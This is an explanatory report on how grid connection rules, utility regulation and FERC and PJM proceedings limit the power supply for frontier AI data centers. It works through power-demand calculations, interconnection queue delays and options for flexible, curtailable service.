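# Electricity Access and Utility Regulation as a Limit on Frontier AI Computing

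## What does a frontier AI data center need from the power system, and who must approve it?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and run the most capable AI models on clusters of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI requires. Many of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). The largest clusters, or frontier compute, can need as much electricity as a city. In most places, a developer can get that much only with the approval of utilities, grid operators and regulators.

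In the United States, new power plants and power lines typically take several years longer to build than a data center, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt 2026). Grid operators and regulators may therefore now control how fast AI computing can grow, and governments might be able to use that control to govern AI. Both possibilities depend on how much power these data centers draw and who has the authority to refuse it.

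### Power, energy and one large campus

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Utilities measure power in kilowatts (kW), megawatts (MW, 1,000 kW) and gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A machine that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour of energy. Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts the average American household at about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or a steady draw of about 1.2 kW. One megawatt therefore covers the average use of roughly 800 homes, and one gigawatt covers roughly 800,000.

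The largest known AI data center in late 2026 was Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that sizes such sites from satellite images and permits, estimated that its computing equipment draws 1,037 MW. Cooling and electrical losses add about 20% for a company such as Amazon, according to a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, bringing the campus total to about 1,240 MW. Sites like this typically average 60–80% of their capacity, so New Carlisle would use between 6.5 and 8.7 million megawatt-hours a year, as much as 600,000 to 800,000 homes. All U.S. data centers together used 192 million megawatt-hours in 2024. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

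Approvals depend on the campus's peak demand, measured in megawatts, rather than its total energy use, measured in megawatt-hours, because the utility must have enough power plants and lines to supply that peak even if the campus seldom reaches it.

### Working out a cluster's demand

The peak demand of a planned site follows from a short formula:

Facility power = number of accelerators × power per accelerator, including its share of the server × overhead factor

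The overhead factor has two parts. The first, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the servers, such as network switches. The second is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole site's maximum power draw to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators.

NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, packs 72 GPUs into one rack along with their processors and switches. NVIDIA rates the rack at 227 kW at its highest power setting, or 3.15 kW per GPU. For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs the sum runs as follows:

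- Servers: 100,000 × 3.15 kW = 315 MW
- All computing equipment: 315 MW × 1.14 = 359 MW
- Whole facility: 359 MW × 1.2 = 431 MW, or 503 MW with a PUE of 1.4

*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, gives a similar estimate. It allots 5 MW to each block of 1,152 GPUs, or 434 MW for 100,000. NVIDIA advertises a design that fits 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site, which works out to 250 MW for the same cluster. That design uses software to shift unused power between racks and warm-water cooling to leave more of the site's power for the chips. It also depends on the GPUs not all needing maximum power at once. The rated 227 kW is a planning limit rather than a forecast of use, so a developer who wants to run every chip at full power would ask the utility for 430 to 500 MW, while one willing to manage power closely could ask for less.

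Chip counts alone are a poor guide to power demand. An earlier cluster of about 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, had a peak capacity of around 150 MW, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper from EPRI, the electric industry's research institute. The same number of Vera Rubin GPUs needs roughly three times the power, though each does about nine times as many 8-bit operations per second. For the generation between those two, Epoch AI calculated that GPUs use less than half of a site's electricity. The site draws 2.44 watts for every watt that reaches a GPU, with the rest going to other processors, networking, cooling and losses.

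### Who runs the grid and who regulates it

The American grid consists of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines that carry electricity over long distances, and low-voltage distribution lines that deliver it to homes and most businesses. At 431 MW, the 100,000-chip cluster is far too big for the distribution lines and connects to the transmission system through its own substation. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that draws 50 MW or more at one site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. The cluster draws more than eight times the proposed 50 MW minimum.

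In the early 1900s, states gave electric utilities local monopolies. In return, a utility must serve everyone in its territory at rates that the state utility commission approves. The commission still regulates retail sales, meaning sales to the final user. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. In much of the country, a grid operator runs the transmission system and the wholesale market for many utilities. The largest is PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The Northwest, Southwest and Southeast have no such operator, so utilities there run their own systems.

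A data center counts as a retail customer because it uses power rather than reselling it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that regulators have for decades treated even steel mills and refineries as retail customers, subject to state oversight. The boundary between state and federal authority over very large customers was still in dispute in 2026.

### From land purchase to a connection

A developer who wants to build the 431 MW cluster in PJM's territory would usually look for land where the local utility has spare power, since buying from the utility is the most common arrangement and the one most developers prefer. State and local governments can refuse to allow the project on that land under zoning and building rules, and neither FERC nor PJM can overrule that decision. If the project includes a power plant on federal land, the agency that manages the land must also agree.

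The developer then asks to connect to the grid. In PJM, this request goes to the transmission owner, usually the local utility or its parent, and each owner has its own procedures. Engineers study whether the grid could still serve everyone during the few hours of highest demand, typically the hottest summer afternoons and the coldest winter nights, because the existing system has capacity to spare for most of the year. If the study finds a risk, the customer must wait until someone builds the missing lines, substations or power plants. Because a utility has a duty to serve, it generally delays the connection or offers less power than requested instead of refusing outright.

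PJM, the grid operator, gets involved after the transmission owner. It runs further studies and plans for the wider region, but as FERC describes the process, it checks the owner's local projects only for harm to the reliability of the larger system. PJM can object on reliability grounds, but it does not consider whether the data center is a good use of the power.

Since 2003 FERC has set the terms on which power plants join the grid. A plant's developer files a request with the grid operator and takes a place in the interconnection queue, and the operator studies whether the plant would endanger the system. In 2023 FERC required operators to study plants in groups, and required developers to show more evidence that their projects were real before taking a place in the queue. In PJM the developer also pays for the grid upgrades that its request makes necessary. Customers had no such uniform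 process. As of June 2026 PJM's tariff, the rulebook that FERC enforces, contained no study provisions specific to large loads. A project that pairs a data center with a new grid-connected power plant may therefore need separate studies for the plant and the load.

### Firm and non-firm service

A utility that cannot provide firm service, which entitles a customer to power at all times, including peak hours, may still be able to offer non-firm service. Under non-firm service, the grid operator may order the customer to cut its use when the grid is short of power, which is known as curtailment. A data center can comply by pausing or slowing its computing, or by switching to backup generators. Because it draws less from the grid during shortages, it may be able to connect before the new lines and plants are ready. How much computing a data center can pause or slow depends on what the computers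 are doing. Google has warned that search, maps and cloud customers in fields such as healthcare need near-constant service.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, added a service of this kind with FERC's approval in June 2026. It lets a large load use spare power, subject to interruption, for up to seven years. SPP set the time limit to push customers to secure the supply and upgrades that firm service requires. FERC ordered PJM to offer similar options to data centers that share a connection with a power plant. These data centers can take interruptible service until the upgrades for full service are complete, or they can cap their grid draw at an agreed amount, on firm or non-firm terms.

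### Rates, contracts and the two commissions

Once a developer expects to get a connection, it needs a price and a contract. The state utility commission approves the utility's retail rates, which are meant to reflect the cost of service, and can reject terms that would leave other customers paying for the data center's equipment. The commission also applies state law on who may sell electricity to the public. In some states only the local utility may do so, which means a developer cannot buy directly from a private power company.

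FERC does not issue permits for data centers. It regulates the tariffs of utilities and grid operators, and through them it can change the rules for every customer in a region. It can reject or rewrite a tariff if the terms are not "just and reasonable" or if they discriminate unduly between customers. In its June 2026 order, FERC claimed exclusive authority over how transmission companies study the service that large loads need. The order left states in charge of the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of data centers, so a state commission can block an individual customer's contract.

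### Where the electricity comes from

A developer who buys from the utility gets the same mix of power as everyone else on the system. Many developers also sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract for the output of a particular plant, which may be nearby or hundreds of miles away. The plant delivers its electricity to the grid, and the data center takes electricity from the grid in a separate transaction. A PPA can help finance a new plant, but it does not give the data center a grid connection or change the utility's study and any wait that follows.

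With behind-the-meter generation, the power need not cross the public grid, because the plant stands on the customer's side of the utility's meter and feeds the data center over private wires. The data center's owner or another company may run the plant. If the site has no grid connection, the developer avoids the utility's load study and the plant's wait in the interconnection queue, but cannot use the grid as backup. Few developers seem to want to stay off the grid permanently. Epoch AI finds that sites that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually.

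Co-location means placing the data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. Often the plant already exists and has a grid connection, and the data center attaches on the plant's side of that connection. The term overlaps with behind-the-meter generation, which refers to how the power reaches the data center rather than where the data center sits. Co-location may save on new lines, but the data center is still tied to the grid. The grid may have to supply it when the plant stops, and loses whatever output the plant used to send to other customers. Grid operators and FERC therefore have a say in co-location even when the wires between the plant and the data center are private.

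A developer that generates its own power needs approval from other regulators. States make most of the decisions about where power plants can be built and what type they can be. A nuclear reactor also needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can refuse one for safety or security reasons. The license covers the reactor and its operator, so a company that only buys a reactor's output under a PPA does not need one.

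### Air permits and switching on

Nearly every large data center needs an air permit, even if it buys all its power from the grid, because its backup diesel generators pollute. Gas turbines also need one, whether they are the main supply or a reserve. State and local agencies issue most of these permits under the federal Clean Air Act, and can refuse or restrict one if the emissions would exceed legal limits. A turbine that runs all year emits far more than a diesel engine that runs only in emergencies, so the air regulator has a larger role when a developer turns to gas to avoid waiting for the grid.

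Once the substation and any upgrades are finished and the site has its permits, the utility can energize it, often one building at a time. Approval can carry conditions that apply for as long as the site is connected. In SPP, a large load must report its power use in real time, may not raise or lower its draw by more than 20 MW a minute unless instructed to, and must let the transmission operator disconnect it remotely. At that rate, the 431 MW cluster would need more than 20 minutes to go from idle to full power.

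### Why Texas is different

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that carries about 90% of the state's electricity demand. FERC has little authority there because Congress gave it power over transmission and wholesale sales in interstate commerce, and ERCOT's grid lies almost entirely within Texas. Elsewhere in the country, neighboring grids are synchronized, meaning their alternating current rises and falls in step, so power moves freely across state lines. ERCOT's grid is connected to the others by only two links, neither of which synchronizes it with them. FERC (2020) attributes its limited jurisdiction to this isolation.

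The exemption covers the parts of the Federal Power Act that matter most to a data center. FERC states that transmission within ERCOT falls outside sections 205 and 206, under which it reviews the rates and terms that utilities file and orders new ones. The Public Utility Commission of Texas oversees both the wholesale and retail markets in ERCOT and regulates the location and rates of power lines, according to the Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future*, a history of the Texas grid. A developer there still needs air permits, and an NRC license for any reactor, because neither requirement depends on interstate trade in electricity. But a single state sets the rules for connecting to the grid in ERCOT, while FERC and more than a dozen state-level regulators set them in PJM's territory.

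## Why does it take years to get a large grid connection?

According to *Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025), a developer can build a data center in 18 to 24 months, but a grid connection often takes three to seven years. The lines and substations near the site may be unable to carry the extra power, or the region may have too few power plants. A shortage of plants delays the connection because in most markets a utility cannot promise firm service to a large new customer until it can show that enough generation will be available at peak. New plants have to go through the interconnection queue, so a data center may wait both on its own request and on requests that power companies filed years earlier. Many sites face both problems and cannot connect until both are resolved.

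### How a power plant gets through the queue

The developer of a power plant files a request, pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land. In a system impact study, engineers then simulate the grid with the new plant and look for overloaded lines and other problems. Next, in a facilities study, they work out what equipment would fix those problems and how much it would cost. The process ends with an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets the plant's operating terms and its share of the cost of that equipment.

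Because projects share the cost of grid upgrades, one withdrawal can lead to another. Suppose five plants in one area need a $100 million upgrade and split it evenly, at $20 million each. If two drop out and the other three still need the upgrade, each now owes about $33 million, and one of them may also withdraw because its project is no longer profitable. Under the older method, engineers studied projects one at a time in order of application and assumed that every project ahead in line would go forward. A single withdrawal could force them to redo the studies of the projects behind it.

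FERC tried to break this cycle with Order 2023, which requires projects to be studied in groups, or clusters. *Queued Up*, an annual count from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists the other main changes (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). Developers pay higher deposits and must control 90% of the site when they apply and all of it by the facilities study. Grid operators and utilities that finish studies late face financial penalties. The order also introduced penalties for developers who withdraw (S&P Global, 2026).

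Clusters reduce the number of restudies, but the remaining members can still face higher costs when others leave. PJM began studying its first cluster in January 2024 with 306 projects. The number fell to 216 by the second phase and 130 by the third, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026). The system impact studies alone averaged 120, 183 and 152 days in the three phases.

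### Waiting times and completion rates

Berkeley Lab counted 2,061 GW of generation and storage in American grid connection queues at the end of 2025, according to a July 2026 summary by the American Public Power Association. That is well above the combined capacity of the country's power plants, which was about 1,320 GW a year earlier. The total in the queues peaked at nearly 2,600 GW in 2023 and has fallen since, mostly because developers withdrew projects, including more than 750 GW in 2025.

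Most requests never become power plants. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Even among projects that sign an agreement, more than 40% later withdraw.

The wait for the plants that do get built has grown for most of the past two decades. Rand and colleagues found that a typical plant took 22 months from request to operation if it opened in 2008, 36 months if in 2015, and 55 months if in 2024. Berkeley Lab puts the median above five years for plants that opened in 2025. In *Queues Are Healing* (2026), Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the lab's queue data, measured 5.5 years for 2025 and 4.8 years for the first half of 2026.

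Order 2023 has probably contributed little to that improvement so far. A plant that opened in early 2026 after 4.8 years had applied in 2021, two years before the order. The time that failed projects spend in line is a better early sign of the order's effect. The median wait before withdrawal fell from 40 months for projects that withdrew in 2024 to 21 months for those that withdrew in the first half of 2026. Developers seem to be learning sooner that a project will not work, which frees engineers to study the rest.

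Much of the delay also comes after the studies end, and faster studies would not shorten that part. In the limited data Rand and colleagues could find, the median time from a signed agreement to operation rose from 11 months for plants that opened in 2007 to 35 months for those that opened in 2024.

### PJM's first reformed cycle

PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 to work through its backlog and resumed in 2026. Developers had submitted 811 applications for roughly 220 GW by the April 27 deadline, according to Power Magazine's *PJM's First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW*. PJM checked each one for technical information, deposits and control of the site. On August 3 it accepted 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW, according to PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). Natural gas made up 99.8 GW, storage 60.0 GW and nuclear 17.3 GW. Solar,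 which dominated American queues for years, made up 11.8 GW, or 19.3 GW including projects that pair it with batteries.

PJM plans to study these projects in one to two years and expects to sign agreements in 2028. It says no backlog remains from the earlier queues. That is partly because it made older applicants start again. In May it removed 353 projects, totaling 43.1 GW, that had applied in 2022 and 2023 and had not moved to the new process. PJM is also still finishing the previous cluster. Its *Reliability Resource Initiative Draws 94 Applications* scheduled that cluster's agreements for late 2026, but PJM now expects them in early 2027.

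At the historical national completion rate of 13%, about 26 GW of the 201.5 GW would ever run. The new screening should raise that rate, and gas plants are completed somewhat more often than average. Still, one good cycle is unlikely to close the gap between supply and demand. PJM expects demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038, and nearly a third of the accepted capacity is storage, which can only return power that other plants have generated.

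PJM also has 51 GW of projects with signed agreements. PJM says many of these are "either not being built at all" or are delayed by state permits and supply chain backlogs. An agreement gives a plant the right to connect, but the developer still needs permits, equipment, a lender and usually a buyer for the power. Developers can fail to get any of these, especially when prices and interest rates have moved during a three-year wait. PJM has an obvious interest in pointing to causes outside its own process, but withdrawal rates after signing are high nationally, which suggests that its explanation is at least partly right.

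### Why large customers had no formal queue

For decades, utilities dealt directly with new customers of every size, according to *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026) by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers. A utility might see one new steel mill or factory in several years, so it didn't need a formal queue. National electricity demand barely grew between 2000 and 2023. The industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure," said Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

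When data centers began requesting gigawatts of power, each utility improvised its own procedure for connecting them. Julia Matevosyan, a co-author of the ESIG report, compares this to the early years of wind and solar, when the rules for connecting power plants also differed from place to place until FERC standardized them. ESIG recommends a similar federal procedure for large customers, with cluster studies as the number of requests grows.

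Loose rules also made it easy to request power. The data center company Flexential often negotiates with several power providers at once to see which can deliver first, and Latitude Media's *Phantom data centers are flooding the load queue* describes this practice as close to an industry standard. A company that wants one 500 MW data center and asks four utilities for power adds 2,000 MW to the national total of requested power. An article in Utility Dive distinguishes this from speculation, since a serious company has good reason to compare a handful of sites. A speculator may have no tenant or financing, and may hope to sell land that comes with a place in line. Utilities have trouble telling the two apart because both kinds of request look the same on their lists.

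### From 38 GW of requests to about 5 GW

AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility, shows how far a headline figure can fall. It had stopped accepting data center requests in central Ohio because it could not serve them all. In July 2025 the state utility commission ordered it to create a special tariff for data centers, as PUCO (2025) announced. Under the tariff, a developer has to pay a non-refundable fee for a study, wait for the results, and then sign a contract with minimum monthly bills and an exit fee. The figures shrank at each step:

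- All requests in the Ohio queue in September 2025, according to AEP (2025): 38 GW
- Requests whose developers had paid for a study: 13.0 GW, or 34% of the total
- Contracts that developers had signed by February 2026, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks*: 5.6 GW, or 15%
- The signed amount at 85%, the share that AEP uses to reflect the tariff's minimum: 4.8 GW, or 13%

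The last discount is the least certain because it is based on the minimum customers must pay for, and nobody has yet measured how much power these sites will draw. Before the new tariff, the minimum was 60% and AEP used that, which would give 3.4 GW. The timing is also uncertain. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50–60% of data center projects to take longer than the one or two years their developers hope for.

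In September 2025, before any developer had signed a contract, AEP applied the 85% factor to the 13.0 GW of paid requests and put 11.1 GW in its long-term forecast. Five months later, developers had committed to about half of that. A study fee evidently screens out fewer projects than a contract does, so a planner who relied on the fee alone would have overestimated demand.

Some of the developers behind the other 32 GW may have had real projects and taken them to states with easier terms, so the drop does not prove that this demand was imaginary. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association thinks the original figure was inflated, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), and it is challenging the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court. Counting contracts from earlier years, AEP still expects about 18 GW of projects to come online by 2035, according to WOWO,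 an Indiana radio station. That compares with a recent peak demand of between 8 and 10.5 GW for all its Ohio customers.

### What regulators can speed up

Study rules are the clearest example of a delay that regulators control. Outside Texas, a new plant usually has to wait for upgrades that let it deliver power even when lines are crowded. ERCOT, the main Texas grid operator, connects the plant without those upgrades and orders it to cut its output when the lines fill up, a method called connect and manage. Requests there have taken an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement. In other regions, plants that asked for a comparable "as available" service took about 35 months, so the operator's study requirements matter more than the type of service requested. According to a bill summary from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, Texas connects projects about two years faster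 than the rest of the country, and the bill would make other grid operators offer a similar option.

Regulators also decide who pays for grid upgrades. In most regions, power plant developers learn their share of the cost only after the studies, so many apply before deciding whether to build. SPP plans to charge a known fee up front. Developers might pay more, but their costs would be more predictable and the studies shorter. As of June 2026, SPP had not announced the fee, and Grid Strategies reported concern that it could be too high for many projects.

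Large customers have sometimes paid little of the cost of their own grid connections. Commonwealth Edison, which serves Chicago, reported in 2024 that its large customers had paid 8.2% of that cost and everyone else had paid the rest. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, cites this as one reason states have begun to demand longer contracts and more money in advance. Higher upfront payments also discourage speculative connection requests, as Ohio found.

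Permits are the third area, though no single agency controls them. FERC can set deadlines for a grid operator's studies, but it cannot make a state approve a gas plant.

### Equipment, construction and labor

Equipment shortages also delay connections, and a utility commission cannot end them by order. Every large site needs transformers, which raise or lower the voltage between the transmission system and the customer. In June 2024 a presidential advisory council reported that buyers were waiting two to five years for them, up from less than one year in 2020. High-voltage circuit breakers, which cut off the current when something goes wrong, had a lead time of 151 weeks, or almost three years, in late 2023. The Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines, reported in 2024 that its waits had reached five and a half years for the highest-voltage breakers.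 Norris and colleagues collected these figures. New gas plants also depend on turbines, which are in short supply.

New transmission lines take even longer, often seven to ten years from planning to operation, according to the Department of Energy estimate that Brancucci and colleagues use. Regulators can shorten the time spent on permits and route disputes, but not the construction. Putting new wires on existing towers can take as little as two to three years. Skilled workers are also scarce, and the surge in requests is straining the utility staff who would have to study and build everything at once.

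These physical limits set a minimum wait. If a site needs a breaker that takes three years to arrive, cutting the study from two years to six months still leaves a wait of at least three years. The utility can shorten the total wait by ordering the breaker before the study is done, but it may be left with expensive equipment if the customer withdraws. Larger deposits can cover that risk, so regulators have some influence even here.

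### Could flexible customers connect sooner?

A customer that accepts non-firm service might not need to wait for all of this. In the Duke study, average demand across the 22 large grid areas was only 53% of the peak.

Norris and colleagues estimated how much new demand could fit under the existing peaks. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in areas that cover 95% of the country's peak load, and assumed that each area could serve the highest summer and winter demand it had already met. They then added a constant new load to every hour. Whenever the total went above the old seasonal peak, the new customers had to cut the difference. The curtailment rate is the share of their maximum possible energy use that they would give up:

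Curtailment rate = energy above the old peaks in a year ÷ (new load × 8,760 hours)

The researchers raised the new load until the average rate of cuts reached a chosen limit. A rate of 0.25% is equivalent to switching everything off for about 22 hours a year (0.0025 × 8,760). In practice, the cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

| Curtailment rate | New load that fits | Equivalent hours fully off | Hours with any cut | Average length of a cut |
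|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 44 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In nearly 90% of the affected hours, the new customers could keep at least half their load running. PJM had the most room for new load, with 18 GW at a curtailment rate of 0.5%.

These totals are best read as a measure of spare generating capacity. The study did not model transmission lines, and it states that its results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the grid could add. A data center could run without pushing regional demand past its old peak and still overload the line that serves it. Using old peaks could also make the estimate too low, because utilities keep reserves above their record demand, or too high where power plants have since closed. PJM has lost about 15 GW of generation to retirement since 2022, according to Power Magazine's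 *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, so it may no longer have the same margin over a peak it once served.

Brancucci and colleagues used real grid data from one utility in PJM to model a 500 MW data center at each of six possible sites. Four sites ran into transmission limits, but only for 7 to 35 hours a year. A shortage of generation added about 32 hours. They concluded that such a site could reach full operation in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual, if it covered those hours with batteries, generators or reduced computing and contracted for new generating capacity.

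The estimated saving of three to five years depends heavily on the study's assumptions that a data center and a standard connection take two years to build and that major transmission upgrades take five to seven. The finding that the sites seldom had to cut back is more informative. However, cuts caused by transmission events lasted from 4 to 16 hours, compared with an average of about two hours in the Duke study, so a battery sized for the Duke numbers would run out. Google paid for the work and reviewed it before publication, and two of the three groups behind it sell software for flexible connections, as St. John points out in *PJM needs flexible data centers. Here's a blueprint*.

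In a Harvard simulation, flexibility alone increased the number of workable sites by only 9–21%, according to the Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition*. Choosing better locations did more, and might cut the wait from 5–8 years to 12–18 months, though the researchers present this as a proof of concept. It would do little for a developer whose site is already fixed in a crowded area.

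It is also unclear whether AI companies would accept the interruptions. Data centers have seldom joined programs that pay customers to use less power at peak times, because their contracts often promise near-constant service, the payments were small, and a building with many tenants has to get all of them to agree. Training a model is easier to pause than answering users' questions, but EPRI estimated in 2024 that answering them takes about 60% of a model's yearly energy. Some computing can be delayed, as Google has shown by postponing non-urgent work during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and elsewhere. According to Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility*, a later Duke study by Martin Ross and Jackson Ewing did not resolve how AI workloads would adjust or who would enforce the cuts.

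Judged only by lost computing, the trade looks good for the developer. Even at a curtailment rate of 1%, a site would lose the equivalent of less than four days of computing a year, and it might start years earlier. Uncertainty is probably the harder problem, because a company needs to know how often the cuts will come, how deep they will be and how long they can last before it buys batteries or promises service to customers.

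A data center's promise to cut back its power use can shorten the wait only if the utility takes that promise into account. Utilities typically ignore such commitments and study a large customer at its full demand under the worst conditions, according to a policy memo from Duke's Nicholas Institute. A flexible data center then triggers the same upgrades, and the same wait, as an inflexible one. The memo proposes that state regulators require utilities to count these commitments and study flexible customers first. In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a related proposal that would let large customers connect before the region has enough generation for them if they agree to be among the first to cut back.

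## What rules have FERC and the PJM grid operator set for data centers?

FERC rejected most of PJM's August 2026 proposal within two months, partly because the plan intruded on state authority. By then, FERC had spent a year working out how far its authority over large customers extends, after the Energy Department pressed it to claim more authority. The question is most urgent in PJM, which has bought too little generating capacity for the data centers it expects and has few ways to make them wait.

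### The Energy Department's directive and the states' objection

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early outline of a possible regulation. He used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary submit a proposal to FERC and require a response, although FERC's commissioners decide the outcome. Wright proposed standard procedures and contracts for connecting large loads to the transmission system, like those FERC already sets for power plants. He also suggested studying a data center together with a new power plant at or near the same connection point, since the pair might need fewer grid upgrades than either would alone.

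The department asserted that FERC has jurisdiction over these connections, according to the law firm White & Case. State regulators objected that connecting a retail customer such as a data center is part of the retail service that states oversee, even if the customer is large enough to need a transmission line. If FERC took over those connections, states would lose much of their ability to set conditions on them.

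The New Jersey Board of Public Utilities wanted a regional check. It argued in a related case that state oversight would not be enough, because one state's data centers can raise costs and weaken reliability across PJM, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).

In April 2026 FERC agreed with Wright that reform was urgent, and in June it acted on a narrower legal basis than the department had proposed. Its order to PJM covers the transmission service that an "eligible customer" takes on behalf of a large load. That customer is usually the utility or another company that supplies the data center. FERC can therefore set rules for studying and delivering the power without regulating the data center's purchase of it.

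### What a section 206 order can compel

Two sections of the Federal Power Act govern changes to a grid operator's tariff. Under section 205, the operator proposes a change, and FERC decides whether it is just and reasonable. Under section 206, FERC can review rules already in force, either on its own initiative or in response to a complaint. It must find the existing tariff unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before it can write replacement terms that the operator has to follow.

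This process starts with a show-cause order, in which FERC explains why the tariff appears to be unlawful and tells the operator to defend it or say what would fix it. Commissioner David LaCerte said, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators failed to address its concerns about large loads (Ethan Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, Utility Dive, 2026).

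FERC can use section 206 to change how PJM studies a data center, what kinds of transmission service it offers and how it charges for them, but not to make a company build a power plant or to rewrite a retail contract. The June order to PJM names dozens of companies but leaves out five municipal and cooperative transmission owners that the law exempts from FERC's direct authority. FERC can still review those owners' rates where they form part of PJM's tariff.

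### The December 2025 order on co-location

FERC had already used section 206 on PJM once, in a co-location case it opened in early 2025 after a dispute over Amazon's plan to take power directly from a Talen nuclear plant. On December 18, it found that PJM's tariff lacked clear and consistent terms for power plants that supply co-located data centers and for the customers that buy transmission service for those sites. This had led to unequal treatment, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders PJM to Establish Terms and Conditions in Its Tariff* (2025).

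The order required PJM to offer co-located sites an interim service and two capped services, called firm and non-firm contract demand. Suppose the 431 MW cluster sits beside a plant that supplies 400 MW. The cluster could contract for 31 MW of firm grid power, and PJM would plan for 31 MW instead of 431. If the plant failed, automatic equipment would have to stop the cluster from drawing more grid power than its contract allows.

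Non-firm contract demand service is available only when the transmission lines have room and the grid is not in an emergency. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, these customers pay no capacity charge because PJM does not have to secure generation for them. A data center with its own power plant can save a lot of money with this service if it can tolerate the interruptions.

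FERC also rejected PJM's rules on netting, which let a customer subtract its on-site generation from the demand it pays for. PJM had written them for small installations such as rooftop solar. A data center could have subtracted hundreds of megawatts and still drawn power from the grid when its generator broke down, and other customers would have paid for the backup.

In April 2026 FERC told PJM to revise its compliance filing, and in June FERC accepted part of the next version and rejected part. The June decision set terms for the three services and gave customers with behind-the-meter generation an alternative to ordinary full service, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing* (2026). FERC's December order made no findings on PJM's capacity market, leaving open who would supply generation for data centers that do not bring their own.

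### Six show-cause orders in June 2026

On June 18, 2026, FERC issued separate show-cause orders to all six grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, MISO in the Midwest and South, SPP, and the operators in California, New England and New York. FERC said that a single solution would not suit regions with such different markets. It asked each operator to justify or change its rules in five areas:

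- How customers apply for transmission service and how engineers study the requests
- How to keep large loads from shifting costs to others, and how to disclose transmission costs
- Terms for co-location and behind-the-meter generation
- New transmission services for large loads that can reduce their use
- Studies of power plants that serve large loads at the same site or nearby

The operators and their transmission owners had 60 days to respond. They also had to report within 30 days how they would secure enough generation for existing and new large loads. FERC could ask for that report from everyone, but the five areas mostly concern the use and cost of the grid, where FERC's authority is strongest.

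For PJM, FERC left co-location to the earlier case and focused on data centers that rely on the grid. It suggested a standard contract to recover the cost of the upgrades a large load needs, so that other transmission customers would not have to pay if the project changed or failed. According to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026), consumer advocates from five states replied that FERC had not addressed how PJM divides the cost of network upgrades. That division matters because a utility can recover the full cost from the region and still charge much of it to households.

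FERC said it did not intend to disrupt existing deals and told PJM to allow time for agreements close to completion. The orders therefore affect developers with well-advanced projects less than those starting now. They do not cover regions without a grid operator, such as much of the Southeast, but FERC kept the Energy Department's rulemaking open for possible action there.

### The November 2026 filings

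The grid operators filed their main proposals on November 16, almost five months after the orders. Five of the six had submitted tariff changes by November 19, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). Howland reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026) that PJM proposed to rebuild its study process, while other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and disclosure of costs.

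PJM's plan, Fast Energization, would study new power plants and large loads together and complete the studies in one year instead of two. Developers would get early estimates from a quick screening round, then have to put up money and prove readiness sooner than they do now. The studies would also show states how much of each transmission upgrade was due to data centers, so that state commissions could charge data centers for that share. PJM (2026) describes study time as the part of the delay that its planners can influence.

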